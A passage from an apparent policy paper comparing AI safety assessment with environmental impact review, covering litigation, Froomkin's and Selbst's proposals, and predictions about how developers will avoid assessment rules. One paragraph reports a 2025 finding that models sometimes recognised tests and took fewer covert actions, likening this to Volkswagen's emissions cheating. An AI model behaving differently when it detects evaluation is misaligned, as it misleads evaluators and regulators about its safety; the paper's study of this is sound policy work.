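Relying on public officials has some advantages. An attorney general doesn't have to show personal harm to bring a case. State lawyers can demand confidential documents, and they have less reason than a rival or a hostile neighbour to sue merely to cause delay. But they have limited staff and other priorities, and some will have political reasons to leave a large employer alone. If they decline to bring a case, nobody else can bring it instead.

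NEPA's history would look very different under the same rule, because private groups brought the cases about the Idaho logging road and the four pipeline upgrades. If only the government could have sued, both projects would probably have gone ahead without anyone learning how the agency had divided its review. A small number of AI cases over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that developers are assessing their models well.

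### Where a model is unlike a road

AI models change much faster than roads. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may change the model or the software around it. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. If a court took as long to rule on an AI model as American courts take to rule on an impact statement, the model would have been out of use for years by the time of the ruling.

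Slow lawsuits are thus even less useful for AI than for roads. But frequent releases give the regulator one advantage. A mining company may apply for one road in a decade, while a large AI developer might release several models a year and has to deal with the same officials each time. A developer that misleads them about one model will still need their goodwill for the next. This helps only if the officials find out before the next release and can make that release harder.

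Unlike the wildlife in an environmental assessment, an AI model can behave better because it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they did. An honest evaluator with enough time and full access could therefore still get the wrong answer. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions while the test lasted, though an AI model can change its behaviour under test without anyone having planned it.

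Environmental review offers little guidance on models that can recognise a test, because its remedies mostly address assessors who are careless, rushed or dependent on the applicant. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, two independent teams may both report that it is safe. The analogy with environmental review therefore makes AI assessment look easier than it is. An evaluation that finds no problems in a model's behaviour deserves less confidence than a survey that finds none in a stream.

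Late assessment should do less damage than it does in construction if a company keeps its model on its own servers. A regulator could order the company to switch the model off without leaving a half-built hospital or a mountainside of loose peat, although customers who depend on the model would object. Late assessment should do more damage than in construction if people have already downloaded the model's weights, because collecting every copy is impossible, whereas engineers can dismantle a dam.

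### Earlier proposals to copy the impact statement

Legal scholars were applying ideas from NEPA to digital technology before frontier AI existed. Froomkin wanted governments and companies to publish a privacy impact notice before they began large-scale surveillance of public places. The notice would work much like an environmental impact statement, and the public could sue if it was incomplete. He expected few people to read the notices, but thought journalists and campaign groups would read them for everyone else.

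Froomkin also knew NEPA's weaknesses. He estimated that perhaps one in a hundred projects that reach an environmental assessment goes on to a full impact statement. Many avoid it because the applicant promises to reduce the damage, and the agency then finds that what remains isn't significant. Critics say this lets applicants evade the full statement. Others consider it NEPA's greatest success, because fear of the full statement leads applicants to design less harmful projects. Froomkin concluded that nobody could settle the argument, because agencies seldom check whether the promised measures worked or were even carried out.

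In much the same way, an AI developer whose model scores badly may add filters and monitoring, then judge the remaining risk acceptable. The rules should encourage this if the safeguards work. To find out whether they do, somebody has to compare what the developer predicted at release with what users later managed to do. Froomkin wanted follow-up reports for this reason, and thought they would be easier to produce for data collection than for the environment because the information is already on a computer. AI companies likewise keep logs of how people use their models, though privacy limits what they can publish.

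He took seriously the complaint that fear of lawsuits makes impact statements bloated and hard to read, but thought an overlong privacy notice might still be better than none. That was reasonable when companies disclosed almost nothing. The argument is weaker for AI developers that already publish long reports, because added length makes the important results harder to find.

Another proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), came from the AI Now Institute, a research centre. It set out a process for government agencies that use automated systems to make decisions about people. An agency would disclose a system publicly before acquiring it, hold a comment period, allow a further period in which people could challenge the agency, and renew the assessment regularly. Of the proposals here, this one dealt most directly with the need for a record and a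 challenger. But it covered only public agencies, so it would not have applied to a private company's decision to release a model.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also took the impact statement as a model, but warned that NEPA's step-by-step paperwork had limited policymakers to evaluating effects piecemeal. Frequent updates to AI models could cause the same problem.

### Selbst's warning about companies

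Selbst gave the most detailed warning in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He described two purposes for these assessments. The first is to make designers think about harm early, while the design is still easy to change. The second is to leave documents that lawmakers and researchers can learn from. He expected companies to undermine the first purpose, because the people who know enough to do an assessment work for the business that wants the product.

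His explanation does not depend on bad faith. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into American discrimination law. Companies responded to vague legal duties by setting up offices, training courses and written policies. Managers translated the law's aims into business terms, such as the risk of being sued. Judges came to treat the offices and policies as evidence that a company was obeying the law, even where the discrimination continued. An AI company could similarly end up with a safety framework, a safety committee and a 200-page report that exist mainly to show that it has them.

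Selbst compared this danger with Canada's system for assessing government algorithms, a questionnaire of about 60 mostly multiple-choice questions. The total score places each algorithm in one of four risk levels. Officials can fill in the questionnaire quickly and compare scores, but a yes-or-no answer about whether an algorithm uses personal data does not show why the designers chose that data or what they rejected. Selbst also noted doubts about how often departments completed the questionnaire, and cited a 2021 newspaper report that Canada's defence department had skirted the rules.

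He favoured open-ended questions combined with concrete minimum standards for results. An assessment needs both, because a careful procedure can still approve a harmful outcome that nobody has ruled out. A satirical paper he discusses illustrates this with an imaginary algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food, which passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency.

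Selbst disagreed with Froomkin and with Reisman and colleagues about how much companies should have to publish. He thought that companies forced to publish everything would resist the law and write vaguer documents, and that a strong regulator might learn more by reading them in private. California's mixture of public reports and confidential summaries is a compromise between the two views. Selbst's approach is vulnerable because it depends on a regulator with enough staff and independence to act on what it reads. He himself warned that secrecy makes it easier for companies to win the regulator over.

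More hopefully, he argued that the second purpose can still be achieved with partial compliance. If three of six developers write honest, detailed reports, lawmakers can learn from those three, and the others may come under pressure to match them. This has some support in AI, where several companies published detailed results on dangerous abilities before any law required it. Assessment could therefore still be useful even if avoidance occurs as predicted.

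### What kind of prediction the record supports

The premises hold in modified form despite the objections. Developers control most of the evidence before release. Delay is expensive and the American penalties are small, but reputation matters, especially for harms that customers would notice. The rules leave developers plenty of discretion, and very few outsiders can challenge how they use it.

We can use the environmental record to predict with some confidence what forms avoidance will take, but it is much harder to predict how common avoidance will be. Lawsuits never revealed what share of NEPA reviews were inadequate, so there is no rate to apply to AI. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusually careful or careless company could change any average.

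The five predictions below are falsifiable inferences from the environmental record and the incentives that the AI laws create. No court, regulator or study has established any of them.

**Developers will use the lighter track more often.** Among models released by signatories of the EU Code, the share that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an older model will be higher in 2028 than in 2027. Exemptions tend to spread once people learn how to use them, and every fully assessed model can serve as a reference for others. A flat or falling share would count against this prediction, but the AI Office would have to publish the totals for anyone outside to check, because the model reports are confidential. A rising share would not by itself prove avoidance, since cheaper versions of existing models may become more common. Evidence from outside testers that some exempt models were clearly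 more dangerous than their references would be more worrying.

**Safety frameworks will contain fewer precise promises.** All three state laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer lowers its legal risk by promising less or making its promises vaguer. Between 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2029, the number of commitments that tie a particular test result to a particular safeguard will fall in most large developers' frameworks. If the number holds steady or rises at half of these developers or more, the prediction is wrong. Pressure from customers or the AI Office, or competition over safety, might cause that.

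**States will punish missing paperwork before they punish poor assessments.** Through the end of 2028, any penalties that states collect under these three laws will be for missing documents, late incident reports, false statements or clear breaches of a framework. American judges have found it much easier to fault an agency for failing to explain itself than for doing mediocre science, and the AI laws likewise lead officials to look for procedural failures rather than poor testing. This prediction would be wrong if a state collected even one penalty for bad testing from a developer that had published everything on time, told the truth and followed its framework.

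**Few of the first Illinois audits will find serious failures.** Of the reports published by the end of 2029, no more than one in five will conclude that a developer materially broke its own framework. Developers will probably choose their auditors, and they can write frameworks that are easy to follow. A low share of adverse findings could also mean that companies fixed their problems because they knew an auditor was coming. Repeat tests by a second team would help to distinguish between these explanations, as they did in Gujarat.

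**System cards will get longer without becoming more useful.** A company can publish a long card and still assess its model too thinly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 in 2023 was 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025 was about 120. Much of the growth came from additional tests, which is welcome. But lawyers now have to consider how each sentence would look in a complaint from an attorney general, and adding a qualification is safer than removing one. By the end of 2028, the typical card for a leading developer's best model will be at least 50% longer than in 2026, but fewer than half of the cards will compare what the developer predicted about its previous model with what happened after release.
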